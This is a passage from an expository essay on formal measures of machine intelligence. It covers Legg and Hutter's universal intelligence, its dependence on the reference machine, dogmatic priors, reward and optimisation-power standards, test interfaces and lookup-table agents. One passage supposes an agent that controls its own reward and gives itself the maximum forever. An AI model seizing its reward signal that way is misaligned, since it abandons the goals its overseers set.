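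Hibbard also questions whether Occam's razor is the right principle for weighting environments. When a predictor searches for a program that explains its data, it makes sense to prefer short programs. In a measure of intelligence, however, the programs are questions rather than possible answers, and longer programs can be harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. He leaves the matter open, since we might also want to weight environments by how likely they are to occur.

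The predictions of Solomonoff's method are guaranteed to converge on the right probabilities for any source of data that a computer could simulate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that this guarantee doesn't depend on the method's preference for short programs. It holds because the method gives every computable hypothesis some weight above zero, so enough evidence can always give the true one the most weight. Other weightings that leave nothing out would have the same guarantee. The guarantee therefore can't justify the particular weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. Those weights need a justification more than a predictor's do, because an intelligence score has no stream of evidence to correct them.

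### Why the invariance theorem does not protect rankings

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, and the standard reply is that this hardly matters. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

By the *invariance theorem*, an object's complexity measured on machine V exceeds its complexity measured on machine U by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that lets V run anything written for U. An interpreter in the other direction gives the matching limit. If both interpreters are at most 200 bits long, the two measurements differ by at most 200 bits, which is trivial for an object whose complexity is a million bits.

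*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how researchers in algorithmic information theory prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine, and so treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant. This works well for compression and prediction. Leike and Hutter note that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant.

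Sterkenburg warns that the constant is "not innocuous", and that its effect depends on the order of our choices. If we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the disagreement per symbol shrinks to zero. But if we fix a sequence first, we can choose machines that make the disagreement about it as large as we like. The second case applies to a measure of intelligence, since the environments already exist when someone picks a machine.

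The constant appears in an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a difference of 200 bits in complexity changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or more than 10⁶⁰. If an agent scores 0.9 on one machine, the theorem guarantees only that it scores at least 0.9 × 2⁻²⁰⁰ on the other, which is less than 10⁻⁶⁰. That bound is too weak to guarantee that two agents keep the same ranking when the machine changes.

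Suppose that on a second machine, the three imaginary environments from the previous section have complexities of 5, 6 and 1 bits. The agents and their performance stay the same.

| Environment | Complexity on first machine | Complexity on second machine | Weight on second machine | Specialist's value | Simple learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 bits | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 0.6 |
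| C | 10 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 |

On the first machine, the learner scored about 0.275 and the specialist about 0.001. On the second, the specialist scores 0.5, while the learner scores 0.025 from A, about 0.009 from B and 0.05 from C, for a total of about 0.08. No complexity differs by more than nine bits between the two machines, so they could be close by the standards of the invariance theorem and still rank these agents in opposite orders.

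Hibbard showed that someone can deliberately build a machine that favors any chosen environment. On his machine, the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, which therefore gets half of the available weight. Ordinary programs still work, but only after a long run of zeros. With ten zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. If the chosen environment is chess, an agent's universal intelligence score depends almost entirely on how well it plays chess. Deep Blue would then outscore nearly every human, although Legg and Hutter cited its very low score in support of their formula.

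### How much of the score comes from very simple environments

No one would choose Hibbard's machine in good faith, but an ordinary machine has a milder form of the same problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that about sixteen environments, those with a complexity of four bits or less, would carry around 95% of the weight. All the more complex environments, where more interesting things might happen, would share the remaining 5%.

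That estimate is rough, and it assumes a machine so compact that a whole environment fits into four bits. Hibbard observed more generally that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. The invariance theorem is least useful for these environments, because a difference of a few bits between machines matters most when the programs are only a few bits long.

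Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that the resulting scores would match what we mean by intelligence. They compare an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above with another that does reasonably well in every environment. The first would almost certainly score higher under the formula, but it isn't clear that we should consider it more intelligent. A genius who was bad at simple problems would score poorly.

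Agents may encounter mostly simple patterns even in complex environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two possible actions, where one sequence of n actions leads to a complicated region and all others lead somewhere very simple. An agent that chooses at random has one chance in 2ⁿ of finding the complicated region. With n = 20 that is about one in a million, so nearly every agent would find this environment trivial, although its program is long.

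Legg and Hutter can fairly reply that the weight in a sum over infinitely many environments must concentrate somewhere, and that an agent that fails at the simplest patterns cannot be called generally intelligent. But "a wide range of environments" was central to their definition, and most readers would not take that phrase to mean a handful of tiny programs.

### Leike and Hutter's rigged machines

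Leike and Hutter worked out how much the choice of machine can affect the measure. Hutter was criticizing his own work, since he had invented AIXI and helped write the formula. Their version of the measure discounts future rewards and admits slightly more environments than the original.

Leike and Hutter's main tool is the *dogmatic prior*. A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with before seeing any evidence. They start with any computable agent, however foolish, and define an environment that behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect, as long as AIXI acts as that agent would. The first time AIXI does anything else, it enters "hell", where the rewards stop forever. They then construct a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so AIXI starts out nearly certain that the environment is real.

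Suppose AIXI gives the threatening environment a probability of about 99% and divides the remaining 1% as usual. If it departs from the creed, it can expect a reward of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it is rewarded only if the threat is empty. It will therefore obey whenever it expects obedience to bring more than 0.01. While it obeys, it can't discover its mistake, because the threatening environment and the ordinary ones would produce the same observations.

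If AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits, and the policy that a dogmatic prior makes it follow gets only every third bit right, AIXI will get a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. This doesn't happen if AIXI considers only the next reward, because a threat about later rewards then has no effect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a choice that stops AIXI from ever acting optimally, and describes weights based on Kolmogorov complexity as the natural choice.

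Leike and Hutter draw three consequences for universal intelligence:

- If we keep the measure fixed but build AIXI with a different machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest that any agent can get.
- If we keep AIXI fixed but change the machine behind the measure, AIXI can score below 0.01 while other agents score above 0.99. The proof puts nearly all the weight on an environment that looks at the agent's first action, pays nothing forever if it is the one AIXI would take, and pays the maximum forever if it is not.
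- Any computable agent can come as close as we like to the top score on some machine. This includes an agent that does nothing.

In a related example, one environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there decides whether it gets the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. Every agent that starts with the good action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the bad one scores below 0.001. No agent that acts deterministically, as all of Leike and Hutter's agents do, scores anywhere in between. The score reflects one guess made before the agent had seen anything, even though it looks like a fine-grained measurement of ability.

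They also reproduce the no-free-lunch result under a weighting based on simplicity. For agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps, they describe a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. Where a bit is 1, the environment receives the opposite of what the agent chose. All the scrambling patterns have the same length and therefore the same weight, so on average the agent's choices make no difference, and every agent is equally intelligent by this measure. Hibbard had suggested looking for a machine with nearly this property seven years earlier.

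Comparing agents environment by environment, without weights, does not show that any agent is better than another. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any reference machine, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every agent is Pareto optimal.

The proof that every agent is Pareto optimal starts from the assumption that some rival does better than a given agent in one environment and never does worse in any other. The two must at some point act differently after the same history. We can then write a program for an environment that replays that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the next action matches the first agent's and no reward otherwise. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. An agent that always guesses zero heads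 in the Two Coins Game is Pareto optimal for the same reason, since some computable environment rewards exactly that habit.

Agents can be ranked only by weighting the situations they might face, and the weights depend on which universal Turing machine is chosen. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They mention one alternative that doesn't depend on the machine, under which an agent passes if its average performance eventually approaches the best possible from the position it has reached. But an agent can pass by entering a trap where rewards are low and its actions make no difference, because it is then doing as well as any agent could from there.

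The machines in these proofs are contrived. The proofs show that no theorem can guarantee the measure is reliable on all machines, but they leave open whether two machines a sensible person might choose would give conflicting results for any agents we care about. Anyone who defends the measure on these grounds has to say what makes a machine sensible.

### Attempts to find a natural machine

Hutter proposed a test based on interpreters. If a machine and a familiar reference machine each need only a short interpreter to run on the other, there should be little room for hidden bias. Leike and Hutter object that this merely transfers the choice to the reference machine. The test would exclude the scrambling machine for long lifetimes, but their figures suggest it could admit some machines with dogmatic priors. With the threshold for obedience set at 0.001, such a machine needs only about 10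 extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the reference machine, the prescribed policy and the threshold, which can all be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine by considering all universal machines at once. He modelled a random walk among them, in which the length of the interpreters between two machines set the probability of moving from one to the other. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it favoured could arguably be called natural, but Müller found that no stable pattern exists.

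Averaging over every universal machine replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of weights for the machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studied such averages for sequence prediction and proved that any weighted mixture of the priors of all universal machines is itself the prior of some universal machine. Every such prior can also be written as a mixture of this kind. Young regards this as partial progress on the search for natural machines, because it shows that arbitrary averaging can't produce a special class of them.

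Young's method can learn from data, though. As it sees more sequences from one source, it shifts weight towards machines that predict that source well, and in the long run its extra error per sequence falls to zero. Someone could also use data about our world to set the weights in an intelligence measure. The measure would then depend on which data they collected, and that choice would probably reflect human interests.

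*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Each learner's background knowledge, including its preferred programming languages, would then count separately. The choice of machine should matter little for the paper's results about prediction, as long as the machine has short programs for a few standard constructions.

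Agreeing on a reference machine would usefully make scores comparable, much as agreeing on a unit such as horsepower does for engines. But changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking, while converting horsepower to watts never changes which of two engines is more powerful. Agreeing on a machine therefore partly means agreeing on which agents count as more intelligent.

### Symmetry as a condition on the machine

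We can rule out machines with obvious defects instead of looking for a single best one. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proposes the condition behind the random agent's score of 0: when rewards can be negative, every environment should be as complex as its mirror image. The paper shows how to modify any universal machine to satisfy this, given a suitable way of encoding histories. In the modified machine, each program must begin with the keyword POS or NEG. POS runs the program normally, and NEG runs it with the sign of every reward reversed. The two versions are equally long, so they get equal weight.

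On such a machine, an agent that seeks punishment exactly as another seeks reward gets the negative of the other's score. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows that this follows from a condition that looks much weaker, namely that an agent scores 0 if it behaves the same when rewards and punishments are swapped. The proof combines an agent with its punishment-seeking twin into a new agent that in effect tosses a coin at the start and then acts as one of them throughout. Swapping rewards and punishments makes each twin act as the other would have, so the combined agent behaves the same and scores 0. Its score is also the average of the twins' scores, so those must be equal and opposite.

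On every symmetric machine, the agent that does nothing, to which Leike and Hutter could give a nearly maximal score, scores exactly 0 because it ignores its rewards. So does Deep Blue, which plays to win whether or not winning is rewarded. But symmetry can't make a test broad. If we apply Alexander and Hutter's modification to Hibbard's chess machine, chess and its mirror image each get a quarter of the weight. An agent that worked out from the rewards whether to win or lose would then score extremely well even if it could do nothing else.

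Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence and a suitable machine could measure each of them, even chess intelligence. This position is coherent, but it gives up a single universal score, so each result would need a label naming the machine used.

Alexander and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any measure that takes a weighted average over environments is identical to performance in a single environment. In effect, that environment picks one of the others at random, according to the weights, and stays with it. Averaging over many environments therefore does not guarantee a broad measure, because the breadth depends on the weights.

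### Choosing a bias openly

Hibbard's own proposal for spreading the weight out was to set a minimum size for environments, so that no tiny program could dominate, and a maximum size, so that only finitely many would count. With a finite number, the weights don't have to shrink as complexity grows, and complex environments can even count for more than simple ones. A size limit alone isn't enough, because giving equal weight to all tables of a given size leads back to the no-free-lunch result. So he suggested generating the environments from programs in an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on their length.

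Hibbard also wanted actions and observations to be numbers instead of arbitrary symbols. Short programs that do arithmetic tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, as much of the physical world does, so an agent could learn from cases that are similar but not identical. He wrote that our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we develop by using our minds in the physical world, and that a useful weighting has to abstract from that world.

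Sterkenburg reaches a similar view from the theory of prediction. He suspects that any argument for one natural machine is an argument for a particular bias, and thinks it is more helpful to ask which biases suit which situations. The most recent theory still depends on a choice of weights, since Genewein and colleagues state AIXI's optimality relative to Solomonoff's weights.

A bias towards the regularities of the physical world need not be anthropocentric, since crows and robots live in that world too, and this makes it a better candidate for common ground than human language or school subjects. But people would still choose the programming language and the limits on program length, and the resulting measure would favour agents suited to numerical, roughly continuous surroundings. A system that works only with text or formal proofs could score badly because the surroundings did not suit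 it, much as a rat does on a purely visual test.

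## What counts as responding well

A measure needs a standard of success within each situation, as well as weights that set how much each situation counts. Legg and Hutter use rewards that come from the environment. Other researchers would judge an agent by whether it gets what it prefers, by how well it predicts, or by how well it copes with the world as perceived through its own senses. A thermostat and a chess program are useful test cases because each does one job well, yet few people would call either generally intelligent. The thermostat here is the simplest kind, which turns the heating on when the room is below 20 °C and off when it is above.

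### Reward from outside

Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to one goal. With a reward signal, the agent only ever has to maximise reward, but the environment can give that reward for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. Similarly, a dog may only want treats, but its trainer can give them for almost any trick.

They illustrate their notation with an environment that reports "cold", "warm" or "hot" and gives rewards of 0, 1 and 0.3. The thermostat would do very well in it. If the environment gave the reward of 1 for "hot" instead, the thermostat would still keep the room warm and would earn much less. A chess program would likewise keep winning in an environment that rewarded losing. Each succeeds only where the rewards match what its designers had in mind.

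Putting the goal inside the environment works naturally for an artificial game, but the real world has no built-in rewards. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that in people this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. However, if reward were moved into the agent and the agent had full control of it, the agent could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They concede that "a more accurate framework" would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly, but they keep the simpler version because it is sufficient for their purposes.

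Treating the environment and the goal system as one larger environment doesn't change any scores, but it makes it easier to overlook that somebody chose the goal. A thermostat's goal system is in effect the dial on the wall, which the householder sets. Legg and Hutter try to avoid favouring any goal by including every computable way of giving rewards, but the weights still make some goals count more than others. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) asks whether the choice of reward is inherently arbitrary and proposes a standard one.

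Chen objects that the same reward motivates different subjects to different degrees. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children got more marshmallows if they waited, so a child who disliked marshmallows would have had little reason to wait. A person may also play a puzzle game for fun and give up points that a program would take. This is a serious problem for any test that compares people with machines. Legg and Hutter would reply that if an agent has no wish to use its intelligence, that intelligence is unobservable and has no practical consequence.

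Chen also argues that rewarding success favours greedy agents over patient ones. This objection doesn't apply to universal intelligence, which counts total reward, so a child who waits for a larger prize scores higher. He adds that we can't tell foresight from luck if we look only at the final result. That is true of a single result, but luck matters much less in an average over many environments.

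### Scores below zero

An agent that ignores reward scores 0 on the symmetric reference machines that Alexander and Hutter proposed, where rewards can be negative, and an agent that seeks punishment can score below 0. Suppose one environment rewards a warm room and its mirror image punishes a warm room by the same amount. A thermostat that keeps the room warm in both earns a total of 0. One that warms the room only when warmth is rewarded has a positive total, and one that warms it only when warmth is punished has a negative total.

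| Agent | Warm room rewarded | Warm room punished | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Thermostat that learns what brings reward and does it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Thermostat that learns what brings punishment and does it | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The ordinary thermostat performs best of the three in the environment it was built for, but it gets no credit overall because it never adapts to what the environment rewards. This seems right for a measure of general intelligence.

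The negative score is harder to interpret, because an agent must know a lot about an environment to fail in it reliably. Alexander and Hutter compare it to getting every question wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as getting them all right. We might assume that such an agent wants punishment, and ignore the minus sign. They regard the signed score as a measure of performance and the unsigned score as a measure of the ability to push rewards to either extreme, and consider both equally valid.

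Even if we ignore the minus sign, an agent that skilfully sought reward in half of all environments and punishment in the other half could score 0, because its successes and failures would cancel out in the total. We could make a punishment-seeking agent useful by reversing the rewards it receives, but it can be difficult to tell which agents need this. Alexander and Hutter show that on some symmetric machines, no program can reliably work out from an agent's code whether its score is positive or negative.

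The position of zero on the reward scale also matters if an agent can leave. A player who can leave a slot machine should keep playing if it always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, and leave immediately if it always pays between −1 and 0. If the player cannot leave, subtracting a dollar from every payment gives them no reason to play differently.

### Outcomes the agent prefers

An agent might instead count as successful if it brings about what it prefers, whether or not anyone rewards it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this. It requires a ranking of outcomes by the agent's preferences and some way of measuring the whole range of possible outcomes. If there are finitely many, we can simply count them:

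optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and the room could settle at any whole number of degrees from 0 to 31. Temperatures closer to 20 count as better outcomes. If the room settles at 20, the thermostat has achieved the best of 32 outcomes, which counts as 5 bits of optimisation power. If the room settles at 21, three outcomes are at least as good (19, 20 and 21), so the result counts as about 3.4 bits. An agent with 20 bits of optimisation power can hit a target that makes up about a millionth of the possibilities.

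The score depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count tenths of a degree, there are 320 outcomes from 0.0 to 31.9, and settling at exactly 20.0 scores about 8.3 bits, although the thermostat is no better than before. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews several measures that use a default distribution, which describes what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. This is less arbitrary than counting, but it makes the score depend on the surroundings. On a mild day, when the room would be at 20 °C half the time anyway, the thermostat's success scores only 1 bit.

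The score for a chess win also depends on how the possible outcomes are counted. If a win, a draw and a loss count equally, beating any opponent is worth about 1.6 bits. If the score is based on how often random moves would win, beating an opponent they would beat once in a billion games is worth about 30 bits. The larger figure is a better indication of skill, but only at chess. A general measure would also need a set of situations and a weight for each one.

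Yudkowsky's definition of optimisation power concerns how unlikely a result is without the agent, not how the agent achieves it. One commenter on his post argues that draughts must require no optimisation power, since a program can now play it provably correctly, as predictably as water runs downhill. The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, but the comment shows why the measure can seem unsatisfying. When we judge intelligence, we often care about the method and the resources it used as well as the result.

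A deeper problem is that we usually have to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. Suppose the thermostat jams with the heating on, and the room settles at 31 °C. If we assume that it preferred whatever it brought about, it gets the full 5 bits, the same as a thermostat that works. A stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill would also get a perfect score.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, suggest learning an agent's goals by observing its habits and its resistance to change, and by interacting with it, as researchers do with animals. This works for the thermostats. If we open a window, the working one turns on the heating and brings the room back to 20 °C, while the jammed one carries on as before. It might not work for a chess program that loses to a child, because the program could be a weak player or a strong one that someone has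 set to lose. We would probably ask the programmer which it was, and so rely on a person to tell us the goal.

### Prediction and benefit

We can check whether a prediction came true without knowing what the predictor wanted. This makes prediction an attractive standard, and Chen considers it much easier to test than most alternatives. Supporters also argue that prediction explains how agents achieve goals, since an agent that cannot foresee the consequences of its actions would effectively act at random. A thermostat is a counterexample, because it controls temperature reliably without predicting anything. The argument fits a chess program better, since the program compares moves by working out what could happen after each one.

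Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He includes benefit because he thinks prediction alone is not enough. If it were, a weather forecasting system would count as intelligent, and two people who both foresaw rain would be equally intelligent even if only one took an umbrella.

He distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Spontaneous prediction needs no immediate trigger and uses reasoning, as in planning a route, while reactive prediction is a quick response to an event, as in jumping aside from an oncoming truck. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability". It consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. In one example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One stops buying olive oil until the price falls, and the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune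 renting them out.

Chen defends this definition using the four criteria he took from Carnap. His case is strongest on similarity to ordinary use. We tend to call people intelligent when they foresee something and act on it, and the definition fits the examples of the umbrella and the olive presses well. He accepts that the definition is less simple than its rivals, but thinks its advantages on the other criteria outweigh this.

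Chen's case on exactness is weak. He argues that the definition is more exact because it matches human prediction more closely, but that shows similarity rather than exactness, and it makes people the standard in a definition that is supposed to be universal. "Benefit" is also vague. In Chen's example, an animal licking its wound looks intelligent to an observer who thinks licking helps and unintelligent to one who thinks it causes infection. He replies that the ordinary idea of intelligence is partly subjective too. That may be so, but he criticises reward-based definitions because "reward" means different things for people and machines, and the same is true of "benefit".

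A chess program considers possible moves, predicts where they lead and evaluates the resulting positions. Chen uses chess programs to introduce the idea of evaluating a situation, yet he concludes that today's goal-specific AI systems cannot be considered intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. Within chess, a chess program seems to have both, unless gainability requires a win to be good for the program itself. His description also fits the AI agents of late 2026 poorly, since they can plan long tasks and revise their plans as results come in.

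For fruitfulness, Chen proposes testing people and machines in simulated worlds. In one example, the subject uses the weather forecast or the look of the sky to decide when to hang out the laundry and when to bring it in. The tester compares the subject's predictions with the weather and then measures how wet the clothes are. The test is practical, but the wetness of the clothes amounts to an external reward. Chen also gives no rule for combining the two results, so we can't say which subject is more intelligent if one predicts better and the other ends up with drier clothes.

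One advantage of Chen's definition over counting rewards is that the benefit must come from the prediction. In Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes, the dim player who survives by luck would get no credit. But to apply this rule, we have to find out what the subject predicted. We can ask a person and perhaps inspect a program, but finding out what a crow predicted is much harder, and Chen leaves animals for future work.

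### The subject's own world

Biologists use the word *umwelt* for the world as a particular creature senses it and acts in it. A rat's umwelt is full of smells that people never notice, and a thermostat's contains only whether the room is above or below 20 °C. Testing each subject in its own umwelt would avoid penalising it for lacking human senses.

Gamez (2025), in *P*, applies this idea to prediction. His algorithm adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its normal environment, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to account for the complexity of the predictions and the perceived environment. In two experiments, the algorithm measured the intelligence of an agent in a virtual maze and of another that predicted time-series data. Gamez hopes it could eventually rank people, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale, which would have a true zero and allow us to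 say that one agent has twice the intelligence of another.

On such a measure, the thermostat should score zero because it makes no predictions. If we added a part that guessed the next reading, its score should still be low because its world is so simple. A chess program could score higher because there is far more to predict in a chess position, but its score would come entirely from chess.

Chen discusses umwelts under definitions based on adaptation. He argues that these definitions are too broad, since tardigrades can survive freezing and some viruses can infect several species, yet we don't usually consider either intelligent. This objection is weaker against Gamez, because a tardigrade can survive the cold without predicting it.

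Chen's other objection is more relevant. Gamez holds that a single figure for intelligence requires adding up the results from every umwelt, and Chen replies that nobody can list them all. A history teacher may be brilliant at history but poor at physics, so the total will depend on which umwelts the testers include.

The objection is correct, but it applies to any definition that covers a wide range of situations, including Chen's, since no one can run every possible simulated world. Legg and Hutter's sum also has infinitely many terms, but its shrinking weights keep the total finite. A sum over umwelts needs similar weights, as well as a rule for telling one umwelt from another. If history and physics count as two worlds while all of chess counts as one, the teacher has an advantage only because of how we divided them.

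Scores from different umwelts also need a common unit. Gamez uses complexity, so comparing a rat's smells with a program's chess positions depends partly on the choice of reference machine.

### Bodies, wealth and strength

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent only receives and sends symbols, so its body is part of the environment. The thermostat, considered as an agent, is just the rule that connects a temperature reading to a switch, and the sensor and boiler are part of its environment. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, a person moved the pieces for it, which made no difference to how well it played.

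Participants in an online forum disputed whether Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence is too broad. One argued that a billion dollars would greatly increase someone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, although nobody would call the money intelligence. Physical strength, charisma and good connections seem to raise the same problem. Another participant replied that wealth is a fact about the agent's environment. When we test an agent across all computable environments, it keeps its way of choosing actions from one to the next, but not its wealth.

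The first participant accepted this for money but thought that strength and charisma belong to a person as much as intelligence does. In people, all three depend on the body. The second participant replied that an algorithm cannot be physically strong, though it could have social skills or learn them. By the end, the two mostly agreed that the definition works if we accept the formula's assumptions, and that the one-sentence version doesn't state them.

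The reply is right about the formula. It excludes strength because strength belongs to the body, and it counts charisma that comes from knowing what to say but not from good looks. Mind and body are much harder to separate in a real person, whose brain is part of the body. Nobody can take a human mind out and connect it to a different environment, so any test of a person also partly tests their eyes, hands and health.

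### The same game in a different form

In one game, two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people have to think hard about it, but it is the same game as noughts and crosses, which most children can play. If we write the numbers in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, the winning combinations are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals.

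Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the same effect in an intelligence test that researchers gave to both people and AI programs. The test could present the same information as a string of characters or as a picture. Converting one to the other takes little computation, but people would typically score much better with the picture. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare testing people with strings of bits to testing some machines in surroundings designed for humans.

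An intelligence test can be badly wrong about people who cannot respond in the way it requires. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost the ability to speak and communicated through speech equipment and assistants who could follow his facial cues. A conventional test would have severely underrated him because his answers were so slow and limited. Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was conscious while the people around her thought she was in a vegetative state. Any test given before they realised that she could spell out words by blinking would have recorded no intelligence.

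The right interface is even harder to find for other species, such as rats, which learn some relationships more easily by smell. Timing can matter as much as the choice of sense. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Ayumu, a chimpanzee that could remember the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. Many people struggle to locate even one number in that time, but they would do much better with a longer look.

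Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore want to keep the task the same for every subject and adapt the interface to each one. A fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. They define an agent's score as the best it can achieve under any combination of timing and resolution:

U(π) = max over θ of Υ(π, θ)

Here θ is a particular combination of timing and resolution, and Υ is the agent's long-run score with it.

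Keeping the information the same is not enough to make an interface fair. If we encrypted every chess position and gave the chess program the key, it would have all the information it needed but could not play until someone added a decryption step. An interface can also do too much. Suppose it works out the best move, goes through the legal moves one at a time, and sends the thermostat a "cold" signal only for the best one. The thermostat would switch on at the right moment and play excellent chess, but the interface would have done all the computation needed to choose the moves. It would have done so without adding information in the strict sense, because the best move follows from the position and the rules.

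Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise that converting between forms takes computation, and that a fair interface therefore needs further limits. Their formula avoids the thermostat problem by varying only timing and resolution within a fixed channel, such as a screen. But somebody still has to choose the channel, and a screen would be a poor choice for testing a rat.

The formula for universal intelligence can at least be made independent of arbitrary labels. Alexander and Hutter outline how to modify a reference machine so that an agent's score stays the same if we swap the names of its actions, for example by making "left" mean "right" throughout. The same approach works for observations, but it would not make a string of characters as easy to read as a picture.

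A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because no one can try every interface. An agent that does well has the ability, provided the interface did not do the task for it. A low score may mean that the agent lacks the ability or that the testers have not found the right way to communicate with it. With animals, finding one can take decades. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* extends this concern to increasingly autonomous machines, arguing that evaluations become less accurate as the senses and internal organisation of the tester and the subject diverge, until the tester can no longer reliably recognise general intelligence.

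## Learning and limited resources as part of the definition

A high score shows that an agent responds well, but not how it arrives at its responses. Someone may have worked them all out beforehand and stored them, so the agent only has to look up the right one. Such an agent gets full credit under universal intelligence. Other definitions also take into account what a system used to respond well, such as prior knowledge, practice, computation or energy.

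### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. Suppose programmers list them all and store the ones in which the machine's side sounds sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line.

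This machine would pass the test, although all it does is search a list. Any judgement in its replies came from the programmers. Block concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. He expects some opponents to accept that the machine is intelligent, saying they would still call a valued colleague intelligent if they discovered something very strange inside the colleague's head.

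Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". Their formula scores only behaviour, so they accept that even an "unfeasibly gigantic" lookup table could count as intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. For example, a machine with an hour of stored conversation has nothing to say in the sixty-first minute. But Block can always imagine a machine with more stored conversation. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) make the general claim that for any Turing test, however demanding, some machine could pass it without seeming to have a mind. They also warn against confusing excellent evidence for a claim with the truth of the claim. Passing the test could be excellent evidence of intelligence even if Block is right.

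### A finite table for almost any score

Block's table passes one kind of test. Leike and Hutter use a finite table to prove that computable agents can come as close as we like to any achievable universal intelligence score, including AIXI's (Theorem 11).

Their version of the measure discounts future rewards, so after some number of rounds, all the remaining rewards together count for almost nothing. The table stores what the chosen agent would do after every possible history up to that round, and after that it repeats one arbitrary action forever. The table and the chosen agent behave identically up to that round, so their scores are nearly equal in every environment and therefore in total.

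Suppose the discount rate is 0.95 and the table's score must be within 0.01 of the original's. Ninety rounds are enough, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. If the environment can send only two signals in each round, the table needs about 2⁹⁰, or 10²⁷, entries, one for every sequence of signals it might have received.

A lookup table can also approach the top score under the original formula, which has no discounting. AIXI's expected reward is an infinite sum with a finite total, so nearly all of it comes within some finite number of rounds, and a table can copy AIXI's actions in those rounds.

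The theorem shows that such tables exist, but nobody has a general method for filling in AIXI's table, because AIXI is uncomputable. The entry the table uses at each step depends on everything that has happened so far, so its behaviour changes in response to evidence exactly as AIXI's would. To an observer it seems to learn, although all the learning was done when the table was prepared.

### How big a conversational table would be

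Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English well enough to compress it to about one bit per character. That implies roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. The table needs only one good reply to each thing the judge might type, so we can leave the machine's replies out of the count.

If the judge types 500 characters, or about 90 words, in a chat lasting a few minutes, the table needs about 2⁵⁰⁰ entries, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry per atom, we would run out of room after the judge had typed about 50 words. If the judge types 6,000 characters in an hour, the table needs about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ entries. These estimates are low because a judge can also type nonsense. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 5 × 10⁷¹⁵ possible strings of 500 characters.

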